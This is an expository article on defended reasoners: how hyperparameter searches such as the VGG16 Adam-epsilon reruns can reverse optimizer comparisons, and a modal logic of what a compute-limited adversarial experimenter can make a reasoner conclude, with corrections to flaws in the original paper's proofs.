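# Defended reasoners: conclusions that hold up against an adversary with limited compute

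## Background: how one experiment can support opposite conclusions, and the logic used to describe it

A defended reasoner is a rule for drawing conclusions from experiments, built so that an adversary with limited computing time cannot reliably lead it to both a claim and that claim's negation. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and De Sa, 2021) introduced the idea for machine learning, where researchers compare training methods mostly by experiment, and where careful teams have run the same comparison and disagreed about which method was better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) revisited the work in a dissertation chapter, under the heading of sources of arbitrariness in machine learning.

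The guarantee concerns only contradiction, so a reasoner who always reaches the same false conclusion still satisfies it.

### Training, hyperparameters and logs

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, until the model makes few errors on a set of training examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the error grows fastest) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. Values that somebody has to choose before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the network, are called hyperparameters. An algorithm that carries out the training, such as SGD, is called an optimizer.

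No formula gives the best learning rate for a new problem, so researchers search by trying different values. For each value, they train a model and measure its accuracy on examples not used in training. They then keep the value that did best. Each trial requires a full training run, so they can test only a few of the possible values.

In grid search, the experimenter lists values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Five learning rates and four values of a second hyperparameter require twenty training runs, and adding a third hyperparameter with four values raises the total to eighty. In random search, the experimenter chooses a number of trials and a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, then draws the values for each trial at random from that distribution.

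Both methods therefore need inputs of their own, the search settings (Cooper and colleagues call them hyper-hyperparameters). Grid search needs the grid points, or their range and spacing, and random search needs the distribution and the number of trials. Researchers often take these settings from what the same paper calls "folklore", meaning values that a well-known earlier article recommended and others have copied since.

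A log is the full record of one search. It contains the search settings, the random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices so that others can repeat the run exactly), the result of every trial and the total search time. It is roughly everything used to produce one table of results in a research paper, including the code.

An engineer who wants a working model can stop searching once they find a good one, and how the search went matters little. A researcher usually wants a more general conclusion, such as that optimizer J is better than optimizer K. A poor search on K's side then misleads the researcher, who will attribute the bad result to K itself. Cooper and colleagues observe that researchers mostly follow the engineers' procedure anyway, running a search, perhaps a few times, until they have results that fit the argument they want to make. This can lead even honest researchers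 to wrong conclusions.

### The VGG16 experiment

The main example starts with Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), who asked in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* whether adaptive methods, a popular family of optimizers, produce worse models than plain SGD. Adaptive methods give each parameter its own step size, based on how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. Adam is the best known, and RMSProp is a close relative. Wilson and colleagues compared these methods with SGD and with heavy ball, also called SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

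In one test, they trained VGG16, an image-recognition network with sixteen layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. For SGD and heavy ball they tried learning rates of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. For Adam they tried six values between 0.005 and 0.00005. If the best value lay at the edge of a grid, their rule was to add points beyond it. They left nearly everything else at its default, reasoning that a grid over all the hyperparameters was infeasible and that the initial learning rate and the schedule for lowering it had mattered most.

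SGD had a test error of 7.65 ± 0.14%. The best adaptive method, RMSProp, had an error of 9.60 ± 0.19%, so Adam did no better than that. Wilson and colleagues found that SGD and heavy ball also beat the adaptive methods on their language tasks, and suggested that practitioners reconsider using them.

One of the values they did not tune was ε, a small constant in Adam's update rule that is meant to prevent division by zero and usually defaults to 10⁻⁸. Hardly anyone comparing optimizers at the time tuned it.

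Cooper and colleagues reran the VGG16 experiment with SGD, heavy ball and Adam. They trained for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128 images, with the momentum constant at 0.9. They ran each setting with five different seeds and plotted the mean with error bars of two standard deviations on either side. SGD and heavy ball did better than Adam when ε was kept small, as the 2017 team had found. Adam did as well as the other two when the search was widened to include values of ε up to 10¹².

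The claim p is that the non-adaptive optimizers reach higher test accuracy than Adam. The first search supports p and the second supports not-p. The conclusion reverses even if Adam only ties the other optimizers, because a tie makes p false.

(One detail of the rerun looks like a slip in the write-up. The appendix describes a learning rate that falls tenfold every 25 epochs, which would have brought training to a standstill long before epoch 250. A later account of the 2017 schedule has the rate halving instead. The rerun's accuracy came within 0.3% of the original, so the schedule actually used was probably close to the original one.)

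Choi, Shallue and colleagues had reported a similar result in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019). Using the 2017 team's released code, they reproduced the original ranking when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned the momentum constant and ε by random search, with a final search of only 16 trials per optimizer, SGD, heavy ball, RMSProp and Adam all reached nearly the same test error. They also found that the original ranking was not caused by the 2017 team's unusual choice to pick the winning trial by its training loss.

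### Why a large ε turns Adam into heavy ball

The reason for the flip is a short piece of algebra. Write θ for a parameter and g for its current gradient. Heavy ball keeps a running velocity u and updates as follows, where γ is the momentum constant and η the learning rate:

u ← γu + g
θ ← θ − ηu

Adam keeps two running averages, m of the gradients and v of their squares. Its learning rate is α. Leaving out a correction that fades as training goes on, the rule is:

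m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − α · m / (√v + ε)

When ε is 10⁻⁸, √v normally dominates the denominator, so a parameter with large recent gradients takes proportionally smaller steps. This is the adaptive part of the method. If ε is instead 10¹², √v is negligible, the denominator is practically the same for every parameter, and the last line becomes θ ← θ − (α/ε)m, which is not adaptive. If β₁ equals γ and both methods start from zero, m is (1 − β₁) times the heavy-ball velocity u, so Adam takes the same steps as heavy ball with learning rate η = α(1 − β₁)/ε.

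The formula also explains why changing ε alone would not reveal this. To imitate heavy ball at η = 0.5, with β₁ = 0.9 and ε = 10¹², Adam needs a learning rate of 5 × 10¹². The largest learning rate on the 2017 grid for Adam was 0.005, at which the parameters would hardly move. Choi and colleagues therefore searched over the ratio α/ε, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 in their final search, while ε ranged from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that, on test data unlike the training data, Adam's accuracy also approaches that of momentum SGD as ε grows.

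Choi and colleagues defend Adam using a relation they call inclusion. One optimizer includes another if, with suitable hyperparameters, it can reproduce the other's steps as closely as one likes. Adam includes heavy ball, and heavy ball includes SGD (when γ is zero), so with enough tuning Adam can never do worse than either. On this view, the 2017 ranking came from tuning too few hyperparameters.

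One can object that Adam with ε at 10¹² is no longer really Adam. Practitioners in 2017 wanted to know whether Adam as people used it gave worse models, and a result at ε = 10¹² does not settle that. Choi and colleagues come close to agreeing when they propose counting Adam with the default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers, which removes the contradiction. Cooper and colleagues also note that a narrower claim, about small values of ε only, might not have been reversible. But on this network, even the narrower claim depended on the search. When Choi and colleagues, in their own training setup, kept ε and the other optimizer hyperparameters at their 2017 values and tuned only the learning rate and the schedule for lowering it, all the optimizers reached the same test error within the error bars. Large values of ε can also be useful in practice. In the 2019 experiments,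 the best ε varied over ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and the best result on ImageNet, a large image collection, came from an Adam variant with ε = 9475. The 2017 conclusion was too broad because it was about adaptive methods in general, while the search behind it covered only a small part of what those methods can do.

Reversals can happen without a trick of this kind. Cooper and colleagues also compared SGD with heavy ball on VGG16 and changed only the learning rates on the grid. On the 2017 grid, SGD did best, at a learning rate of 1. On a grid of 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.15 and 0.025, which covers much of the same range, heavy ball did best, at 0.15.

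They found a similar reversal in language modelling when they trained an LSTM (an older type of network for text) on the Wikitext-2 dataset using either heavy ball or Nesterov acceleration, two forms of momentum. Nesterov won on the grid 1, 5, 10, 15, ..., 40, but heavy ball won on the grid 10, 20, 30, 40, which is a subset of the first.

### Why significance tests do not prevent the reversal

A significance test would not have filtered out these results as noise. The 2017 gap was 1.95 percentage points, about ten times the larger of the two ± figures, which is too large for an ordinary test to attribute to chance. Cooper and colleagues tested this directly in a smaller experiment, using logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nesterov beat heavy ball when the grid of learning rates was spaced by factors of two, but lost to it when the grid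 was spaced by factors of ten. They tested for statistical significance and still drew the two opposite conclusions. The searches took about 2 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes, so almost anyone could run them.

The test doesn't help because the experimenter fixes the grid and changes only the seed between repeats, so the error bars measure how much the outcome depends on the seed. For a given grid G, let J(G) be the average accuracy of optimizer J at its best point on G, and K(G) the same for K. The test checks whether J(G) is larger than K(G). J(G₁) may be larger than K(G₁) on one grid while J(G₂) is smaller than K(G₂) on another. Both results are then true, and properly run tests will confirm both, more firmly with fifty seeds than with five. The error comes afterwards, when someone drops the words "on this grid" and concludes that J is better than K.

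Cooper and colleagues compare the extreme case to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a positive result. Statisticians can correct for running many tests and reporting one, but only if they know how many comparisons there were. A published log contains only the search that its author chose to publish, so it omits the grids that the author tried and dropped, as well as those the author would have tried if the first result had been disappointing.

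### The demon, and the choice of modal logic

The worry is therefore about what an experimenter could have shown with other search settings. To make it precise, Cooper and colleagues borrow the evil demon from René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). In the first meditation, Descartes tests which of his beliefs he cannot doubt by imagining a supremely powerful demon who devotes all his effort to deceiving him. The sky, the earth, colours and sounds might all be the demon's illusions. Descartes concedes that he may then be unable to know anything true, but he can still "take care resolutely to withhold [his] assent to what is false", which keeps the demon from deceiving him.

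The 2021 paper adapts both Descartes' demon and his resolution to withhold assent. The demon becomes an imagined worst-case experimenter, defined formally in the next section, and the resolution becomes a reasoner that sometimes declines to conclude anything. Descartes' demon can fake all of experience, but this adversary is much weaker because it has to run real searches with limited computing time. These limits make a defence conceivable. The defence matters even if no such adversary exists, because an honest researcher with an unlucky grid can end up showing the same logs as a malicious one. A reasoner who is safe against the malicious researcher is therefore also safe against the honest one.

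The paper uses modal logic, the standard theory of "could" and "must", instead of the usual statistics because nobody draws search settings from a known distribution. Calculating how probable it is that a researcher comparing SGD with Adam will conclude p would require a probability for each grid the researcher might use, and there is nowhere to get those numbers. People choose grids out of habit, by copying earlier papers, or according to how much computing time is left before a deadline. Showing that a researcher *could* conclude p requires only a list of the allowed settings and the results they give.

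A drawback of this choice is that, in a statement about possibility, a grid no one would ever use counts as much as one that half the field uses. Anyone who finds this too strict has to restrict the allowed settings by hand.

### Possible worlds

Modal logic starts from ordinary propositional logic, with its "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds two operators. ◇p means "possibly p" and □p means "necessarily p". Only one of them is needed, because p is necessary exactly when its negation is not possible, so □p is the same as ¬◇¬p.

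The usual exact definition of these operators goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. A model consists of a set of possible worlds, a valuation and an accessibility relation. The valuation specifies which basic claims are true at each world. The accessibility relation specifies which worlds count as possible from which others, and can be pictured as arrows between worlds. Then ◇p is true at a world if at least one arrow from it leads to a world where p is true, and □p is true at a world if every arrow from it does.

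A model with three worlds is enough to show this. In world *a*, nobody has run a search yet. World *b* has one log, from the 2017 grid, and world *c* has one log, from the search with large ε. The only arrows go from *a* to *b*, from *a* to *c*, and from each world to itself.

To describe conclusions, we add an operator B, where B p means that the reasoner concludes p from the logs it is shown. Let p again be the claim that the non-adaptive optimizers are more accurate than Adam. Then B p is true only at *b*, and B ¬p is true only at *c*. At *a* there are no logs, and the reasoner concludes neither.

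One arrow from *a* leads to a world where B p is true, and another leads to a world where B ¬p is true, so ◇B p and ◇B ¬p are both true at *a*. The formula ◇(B p ∧ B ¬p) is false there because no single world contains both conclusions. The VGG16 reversal has the same structure. Each log supports its conclusion, and nobody contradicts themselves. The conflict is only between two worlds, either of which the experimenter could have brought about.

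Nothing in the last two paragraphs depends on whether p is true. The claim p is about optimizers and has the same truth value in all three worlds.

Some principles hold in every model of this kind, however the arrows run. The most important is the distribution axiom, known as K:

□(p → q) → (□p → □q)

If every accessible world that has p also has q, and every accessible world has p, then every accessible world has q. K comes with a rule called necessitation, which lets one put □ in front of any formula that logic alone proves. The rule applies only to theorems, so it differs from the formula p → □p. It appears as that formula in one list in the appendix of the 2021 paper, although the paper restricts it to theorems elsewhere. The formula fails in the little model because "No log exists" is true at *a* but not necessary there, since *b* and *c* both have logs.

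K and necessitation together imply that if logic proves p → q, then ◇p → ◇q. Later proofs use this principle repeatedly. Its derivation takes five steps.

1. From p → q it follows that ¬q → ¬p.
2. Necessitation gives □(¬q → ¬p).
3. K turns this into □¬q → □¬p.
4. Reversing the implication gives ¬□¬p → ¬□¬q.
5. Since ¬□¬ is the same as ◇, this is ◇p → ◇q.

So ◇(p ∧ q) implies both ◇p and ◇q. The converse does not hold, and B p and B ¬p at world *a* give a counterexample.

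Other axioms hold only if the arrows form a suitable pattern. Three are standard, and each has equivalent versions for □ and ◇.

| Axiom | With □ | With ◇ | Pattern of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | □p → p | p → ◇p | every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | □p → □□p | ◇◇p → ◇p | where two arrows lead from one world to another, a single arrow does too |
| 5 | ◇□p → □p | ◇p → □◇p | any two worlds that can be reached from the same world can reach each other |

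The three-world model satisfies T because every world has a loop, and it satisfies 4 because any world that can be reached from another by a chain of arrows can also be reached from it by a single arrow. It violates 5. The only arrow out of *b* is its loop, so □B p is true at *b*, which makes ◇□B p true at *a*. But □B p is false at *a*, because *a* also has an arrow to *c*.

Suppose the experimenter may also delete logs and start over. That adds arrows from *b* and *c* back to *a*, and between *b* and *c* in both directions. Every world can then reach every other, so axiom 5 holds. The system with K, T and 5 is called S5 (axiom 4 follows from the others). In S5, what is possible does not depend on which world one is in, and in a string of boxes and diamonds only the last one counts. Cooper and colleagues use a version of axiom 5 in their central proof and call it "symmetry", a name most logicians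 reserve for a different formula, p → □◇p.

The belief operator B behaves like □ in some respects. It obeys its own version of K, so a reasoner who concludes p → q and also concludes p will conclude q. The reasoner also accepts every theorem of propositional logic. The 2021 paper adds consistency, ¬(B p ∧ B ¬p), which means the reasoner never concludes both p and ¬p from the same set of logs. It leaves out the counterpart of T, B p → p, which would make every conclusion true, because no experimental method can guarantee that. If p is false in all three worlds, the reasoner at *b* is wrong but has broken no rule of the logic.

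Consistency is a condition on each world separately. Worlds *b* and *c* both meet it, so requiring it does not remove the fork at *a*.

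## The adversary and what it can bring about within a budget

The adversary wants the reasoner to reach a particular conclusion. It can show only real logs, so it can deceive only by choosing what to run and what to show.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

At any moment the adversary holds a set of logs, written L, which may be empty. Cooper and colleagues allow it three moves:

- run a search with any allowed search settings and any random seed, which adds a log to L
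- erase some of the logs in L
- stop, after which the reasoner sees whatever is in L and draws its conclusions

A search procedure in this framework fixes the training algorithm, the model, the dataset and the list of allowed settings. The adversary may have several procedures to choose from, such as one that trains with SGD and another with Adam, but it cannot change the dataset or go outside the allowed settings. It also cannot edit a log, so if a search includes an unfavorable trial, the adversary must keep the whole log or drop it entirely.

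Each of the two opposite conclusions about VGG16 took only four moves: one grid search per optimizer, then a stop. A less honest experimenter might run thirty grid searches for Adam, delete twenty-nine of the logs, and show the reasoner exactly the same logs.

A strategy σ maps each set of logs the adversary might hold to a probability distribution over its next move. The adversary can therefore react to its results so far and make choices at random. Σ is the set of all strategies.

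The adversary cannot control chance. Random search and network training both use random numbers, for instance to set the starting values of a network's parameters. A program gets these numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, G, which turns each seed into an endless sequence.

The adversary picks the seed, but it must choose its strategy without knowing G. The model treats G as a random draw from all possible generators, so the sequences for different seeds are independent and every number in them is equally likely. If the adversary already holds some logs, the draw has to agree with the random numbers in those logs. The adversary knows nothing about the sequence for a seed it has never used. Cooper and colleagues write that the demon "cannot hack the PRNG", and they also exclude adversaries who directly control how the data is ordered and submitted to the training algorithms.

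In the first version of the paper, from February 2021, Cooper and colleagues gave the adversary a new random seed for each run. The final version lets the adversary pick the seed. Within the model this changes almost nothing, because a fresh seed leads to the same distribution of results whether the adversary picks it or receives it. The adversary can also repeat an old run exactly by reusing its seed, but that only produces a log it has seen before.

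In practice the difference could be large, because real generators are public. In a random search with 16 trials, the seed determines all 16 sets of hyperparameters, and anyone can compute them in a fraction of a second without training a model. Suppose half of the possible draws are bad for Adam. Then about one seed in 65,536 gives 16 bad draws, and someone who wants Adam to lose can check a million seeds on a laptop and expect to find about fifteen such seeds. In the model, the adversary would have to run about 65,000 complete searches, on average, to get the same log. A guarantee proved in the model therefore covers a real researcher only if the researcher cannot inspect a seed's numbers before committing to it. Having somebody else assign the seeds, as in the February version, would solve this problem.

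### The definition of "possible within t"

Let σ[L] be the logs that remain when the adversary starts with L, follows σ and stops. Let τ_σ(L) be the total time of all the searches it ran on the way. Both are random, since they depend on G and on the adversary's own coin tosses. For any formula p and any positive number t, Definition 5 of the paper is:

L ⊨ ◇_t p if there exists a strategy σ in Σ such that P(σ[L] ⊨ p) = 1 and E[τ_σ(L)] ≤ t

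The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true for the logs on its left. P is probability, and E is the expected value (average). In words, p is possible within t if some strategy is certain to end with logs that make p true and takes at most t on average.

The L on the left is the starting point. Searches already in L cost the adversary nothing more, so what is possible can depend on where it starts. (Adversaries who start with a store of old logs cause trouble for the central proof, and come up again there.)

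"There exists a strategy" means that a suitable strategy has to exist, but nobody has to find it. The reversal on VGG16 depended on knowing that Adam imitates heavy ball when ε and the learning rate are both huge. An experimenter without that knowledge might have run hundreds of searches before finding the right region. Under Definition 5, only the searches in the strategy itself count toward the budget, as if the adversary had known from the start which grid to use. This overstates what a real experimenter can do, which is the safer error when designing a defence.

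The adversary does not know the seeds, however, because it chooses its strategy before the generator G is drawn. If G were drawn first, the adversary could choose a strategy to suit it. The adversary would then need only a single search to bring about any result that even one seed produces.

The condition σ[L] ⊨ p concerns the final logs, after all the erasing, so it makes sense only if p is something that logs can change. No search can change how good an optimizer is. If p is a claim about optimizers, ◇_t p is therefore true exactly when p is true, whatever the budget. When Cooper and colleagues introduce the definition, they take p to be "Non-adaptive methods outperform adaptive ones" and say that the first VGG16 result shows ◇_t p. The result instead bears on ◇_t B p, the possibility that the reasoner *concludes* p, which is how they write it later in the paper.

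The probability of 1 covers every generator the model might draw, apart from a set with no probability. A plan that works 99 times in 100 does not meet this condition as it stands. The adversary can usually fix that by repeating the plan with new seeds until it works, which raises the cost but makes success certain. (With 64-bit seeds there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to try, so strictly there is a minute chance that none of them works. The argument has to ignore this.)

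For the same reason, one successful experiment does not quite establish ◇_t B p with t equal to the time the experiment took. It shows that the strategy can succeed, but some seeds might give a different result. For example, the MNIST search that favoured Nesterov took 2 hours 20 minutes. If repeats with new seeds gave the same winner 19 times out of 20, the adversary would need 2 hours 27 minutes on average to get that result. The correction is small for results this stable, but it can be very large for noisy comparisons.

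The last condition, E[τ_σ(L)] ≤ t, limits the average total search time, including searches whose logs the adversary later erased. Erasing, stopping and thinking don't count. Because the definition adds up search times, ten machines running for an hour use ten hours of the budget. Cooper and colleagues suggest setting t to an upper limit on what people would consider a reasonable time for such experiments, and note that energy or any other quantity that only accumulates could replace time. They rule out an unlimited t as unrealistic. It would also make the notion useless for a defence, since an adversary with unlimited time can wait for any result that has some chance of turning up.

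### An average budget is not a deadline

"not ◇_t B p" does not mean "nobody can get the reasoner to conclude p in t hours". A simple example shows how much the two differ.

Suppose a one-hour search has a 1% chance of leading the reasoner to conclude p, and no choice of settings does better. The adversary can run the search, erase the log if the reasoner doesn't conclude p, and try again with a new seed. This takes 1/0.01 = 100 tries on average, or 100 hours, so ◇_100 B p is true.

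Any strategy that is certain to succeed must run at least 100 searches on average. Each search adds 0.01 to the expected number of successes, whatever has happened before, and a strategy that is certain to succeed must have an expected number of at least 1. So ◇_50 B p is false.

Suppose the adversary has a deadline of 50 hours and is allowed to fail sometimes. With a 1% chance of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. So ◇_50 B p is false, even though an experimenter with 50 hours of computing time would get the conclusion they wanted about 40% of the time.

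The same calculation works for other numbers. If each try takes time c and succeeds with probability q, the expected time to succeed is c/q. Suppose this is just above t, so that ◇_t B p is only just false. A deadline of t then allows almost 1/q tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is close to 1 − (1 − q)^(1/q), which for small q is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. In the example, ◇_99.5 B p is false, but the probability that at least one of 99 tries succeeds is 63.0%.

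Long tries can be worse still. Suppose a single search takes the whole deadline t and works nine times out of ten. Repeating it until it succeeds takes t/0.9 on average, which is more than t, so ◇_t B p is again false, even though the adversary succeeds within the deadline 90% of the time.

Anyone who cares about deadlines can still use the definition with a higher budget. Let D be the deadline, and suppose some plan takes at most D and brings about B p with probability at least ε (here a small probability, unrelated to the constant in Adam). If the plan fails, the adversary can restart it with unused seeds. The chance of success stays the same, since only the seeds and the adversary's own coin tosses are random. The adversary needs at most 1/ε attempts on average, so the expected total is at most D/ε, and ◇_{D/ε} B p is true. So if ◇_{D/ε} B p is false, every plan that fits into the deadline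 succeeds with probability below ε.

To keep the adversary's chance below ε, the budget t must therefore be the deadline divided by ε. For example, keeping a 50-hour adversary's chance below 5% requires a budget of 1,000 hours. The table gives the upper limit on the adversary's chance for several budgets, assuming that B p is not possible within the budget.

| Budget t, as a multiple of the deadline | Chance by the deadline, many short tries | Chance by the deadline, one try that fills it |
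|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 63% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | about 39% | below 50% |
| 10 | about 9.5% | below 10% |
| 20 | about 4.9% | below 5% |
| 100 | about 1% | below 1% |

Even if B p is possible within t, the adversary may not have brought it about by time t. In the example with ◇_100 B p, about 37% of attempts have not succeeded after 100 hours, and about 5% have not succeeded after 300. Markov's inequality implies that any strategy that takes at most t on average takes 10t or longer in at most one case in ten.

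Cooper and colleagues overlook the size of this factor when they write that if the demon can deceive us with some probability in some amount of time, it can do so reliably with "any larger time budget", because it can keep re-running until it gets the result it wants. Cooper repeats the claim in the dissertation. Re-running does work, but in the example, going from one hour to two raises the chance only from 1% to 1.99%, and re-running until success takes 100 hours on average. The correct statement is that a plan of length D with success probability q makes the result possible within D/q. The February version is more accurate where it says that, unless ◇_t p, a practical adversary cannot "consistently" bring about p. That wording is compatible with a 63% chance of success, though many readers would not expect it.

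Measuring the budget by average time has drawbacks, but so do the alternatives. If success had to be certain within a fixed time, the adversary in the example could never bring about B p, because a run of bad luck can last for any number of hours. A reasoner whose conclusions were mostly noise would then count as safe. Requiring, say, a 90% chance of success by a deadline is probably closer to what a worried reader has in mind, but it is awkward in proofs. Two independent stages that each have a 90% chance of success have only an 81% chance of both succeeding, so a plan made of two acceptable stages can fall below the threshold. Expected times are easier to work with because those of the stages add up to that of the whole plan.

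### Which laws ◇_t obeys

In a Kripke model, ◇p is true if at least one arrow leads to a world where p is true. Here the worlds are sets of logs. The adversary chooses only a strategy, and chance then determines which of many worlds it ends up in. For ◇_t p to be true, p has to be true in practically all of those worlds. Logics of ability, discussed later, often have this form too.

A law of ordinary modal logic may therefore fail for ◇_t, so we have to check each one against Definition 5. The table covers the laws that Cooper and colleagues state in the main text or the appendix, except their version of axiom 5 (◇_s □_t p → □_t p), which needs separate discussion alongside the defended reasoner. As before, □_t p is short for ¬◇_t ¬p.

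| Law | True under Definition 5? | True in ordinary modal logic? |
|---|---|---|
| if p → q is a theorem, then ◇_t p → ◇_t q | yes | yes |
| p → ◇_t p | yes | with axiom T |
| ◇_t ◇_s p → ◇_{t+s} p | yes, with a small repair | with axiom 4 |
| ◇_t (p ∧ q) → (◇_t p ∧ ◇_t q) | yes | yes |
| ◇_t (p ∨ q) → (◇_t p ∨ ◇_t q), where ∨ means "or" | no | yes |
| □_t (p → q) → (□_t p → □_t q), axiom K | no | yes |
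| ◇_t (p → q) → (◇_t p → ◇_t q) | no | no |

Later proofs use the first law, monotonicity, the most. In ordinary modal logic it follows from K and necessitation, and the appendix derives it for ◇_t in the same way. K fails here, so that derivation doesn't work, but the law follows directly from the definition. If p → q is a theorem, every set of logs that makes p true also makes q true, so a strategy that is certain to bring about p is certain to bring about q with the same amount of compute. The law for "and" follows because p ∧ q implies both p and q.

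Definition 5 also immediately implies that if p is possible within t, it is possible within any larger budget. The formula p → ◇_t p is true because if p already holds for the logs the adversary has, the adversary can stop at once without using any of its budget.

The law for two budgets in a row is slightly harder to prove. Suppose ◇_t ◇_s p is true. Then some strategy uses at most t compute on average and is certain to end with logs from which p is possible within s. The adversary follows this strategy to the end, looks at the logs, and switches to a strategy that brings about p from there using at most s compute on average. Expected compute adds up across the two stages even when the second depends on how the first went, so the whole plan uses at most t + s on average.

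Two details of the definition cause problems for this proof. First, a strategy depends only on the logs that the adversary holds now, so after erasing some, the adversary may be unable to tell whether it is in the first stage or the second. Second, the second-stage strategy assumes fresh random numbers. If the adversary reuses a seed from an erased search, it may get the same bad result again. Both problems disappear if the adversary is allowed to remember what it has done and avoids the seeds it has used. This change seems harmless, since any real experimenter has a memory.

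### Why the law for "or" and axiom K fail

For the counterexample, suppose optimizers J and K are so alike that the seed decides which one wins. One search compares them in an hour, and each has probability ½ of winning. The reasoner announces the winner if it sees exactly one log, and otherwise concludes nothing about the comparison. Let p be the claim that J is better, so a single log leads the reasoner to B p or B ¬p. The adversary starts with no logs.

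If the adversary runs one search and stops, the reasoner is certain to conclude either p or ¬p. So ◇_1 (B p ∨ B ¬p) is true.

To be certain of B p, the adversary has to keep searching until J wins. Each search has a ½ chance of this, so it takes two hours on average, and by the same counting argument as before, no strategy has a lower average. So ◇_1 B p is false, and ◇_1 B ¬p is false for the same reason. The law for "or" therefore fails, because with a budget of at least one hour but less than two, the adversary can force "B p or B ¬p" but cannot force either one.

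The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the search compared a hundred equally matched optimizers, the adversary could make the reasoner name some winner in one hour, but would need a hundred hours on average to make it name a particular one.

Axiom K fails in the same example when its first formula is "the reasoner does not conclude p" and its second is "the reasoner concludes neither p nor ¬p".

1. □_1 ¬B p is true, because ◇_1 B p is false.
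2. □_1 (¬B p → (¬B p ∧ ¬B ¬p)) is also true. The formula inside the brackets is false only when the reasoner concludes ¬p, and the adversary cannot force that within one hour.
3. K would then give □_1 (¬B p ∧ ¬B ¬p), which means that the adversary cannot force the reasoner to conclude one or the other within an hour.
4. But it can, by running a single search.

The trouble comes from what □_t means. Since □_t p is ¬◇_t ¬p, it is true when no strategy within the budget is certain to make p false, that is, when every such strategy leaves some chance that p is true. This is much weaker than "necessarily p" suggests. In the example, every one-hour strategy leaves some chance that the reasoner does not conclude p, and some chance that it does not conclude ¬p. It does not follow that there is a chance it concludes neither.

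In the appendix, Cooper and colleagues offer three arguments for K and one for the law for "or". The first argument for K relies on truth in all accessible worlds, which is not what □_t means under Definition 5. The second uses necessitation to infer □_t q from the truth of q, but necessitation applies only to theorems. The third starts from actual proofs of p → q and of p, so it also doesn't cover formulas that are true but not provable. The argument for "or" requires inferring □_t (p ∧ q) from □_t p ∧ □_t q. The appendix proves only the reverse, and the toss-up example is a case where the inference fails.

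The appendix also defines □_t p separately, and this definition is not equivalent to ¬◇_t ¬p. It makes □_t p true if every strategy in Σ is certain to bring about p and uses at most t compute in expectation. Some strategies in Σ use more than t, so □_t p is false for every p, even a tautology.

One could repair this by looking only at the strategies within the budget. K would then hold, because a strategy that is certain to end with both p → q and p is certain to end with q. But the meaning of the matching ◇_t would change to "some strategy within the budget gives p a nonzero chance". The search that works 1% of the time would then make B p possible within an hour. Worse, the adversary could run the search with probability 1/1000 and otherwise stop immediately. The expected running time would drop to a thousandth of an hour and B p would still have a nonzero chance, so t would hardly matter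 unless it became a hard deadline.

The last law in the table is wrong for a more ordinary reason that doesn't involve the adversary's luck. Let p be "there is at least one log" and let q be a contradiction. With no logs, p is false, so p → q is true and therefore possible without any computation. The adversary can also make p true by running one search, but it can never make q true. The appendix mentions one more result, "omitted for brevity", for □_t and "or". If the intended result is that □_t (p ∨ q) implies □_t p ∨ □_t q, the same p refutes it with ¬p in place of q. "There is a log or there is none" holds whatever the adversary does, but given time for one search, the adversary can make either p or ¬p true, so neither □_t p nor □_t ¬p holds.

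The failures of K and the law for "or" do not affect the paper's central proof, which uses monotonicity, the law for "and" and axiom 5. But many textbook theorems about standard modal operators rest on K, so a reader cannot assume that they hold for ◇_t.

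## What it means not to be deceived

Whether an adversary can deceive a reasoner depends on what the adversary can bring about, which ◇_t describes, and on how the reasoner draws conclusions from logs.

### From logs to conclusions

Cooper and colleagues represent the reasoner by a function F, which takes a set of logs L and returns a set of formulas F(L). These formulas are the reasoner's conclusions, so the operator B has a short definition:

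L ⊨ B p if and only if p is in F(L)

F can be as simple as checking which optimizer has the best test accuracy. It always takes only the displayed logs as input.

F does have to satisfy the rules for B from the background section. These rules describe a consistent "Type 1 reasoner", a term from the logician Raymond Smullyan, who classified imaginary reasoners by how much they know about logic and about their own beliefs. In *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, Smullyan (1987) calls a reasoner type 1 if it believes every tautology (a formula true because of its form alone, such as p ∨ ¬p) and believes q whenever it believes both p and p → q (its beliefs are closed under modus ponens).

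Smullyan concedes that this is highly idealized. There are infinitely many tautologies, so the reasoner would need something like immortality to get through them all. In practice, a program can output a short list of claims, and F(L) is then that list plus everything that follows from it.

Closure rules out a reasoner who concludes whatever is at least 95% probable, so such a reasoner is not Type 1. The formula p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a tautology, so a Type 1 reasoner who concludes p and concludes q must also conclude p ∧ q. But given ten independent claims that are each 95% probable, the 95% reasoner concludes each claim and not their conjunction, which is only about 60% probable.

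A Type 1 reasoner who broke the consistency rule even once, by concluding both p and ¬p from the same logs, would believe every proposition. For any q, the formula p → (¬p → q) is a tautology, and applying modus ponens twice gives q.

The reasoner may also stay silent, concluding neither p nor ¬p. Not believing p (¬B p) is therefore weaker than believing ¬p (B ¬p). Even a silent reasoner believes the tautologies, so "concludes nothing" has to mean that it concludes nothing else.

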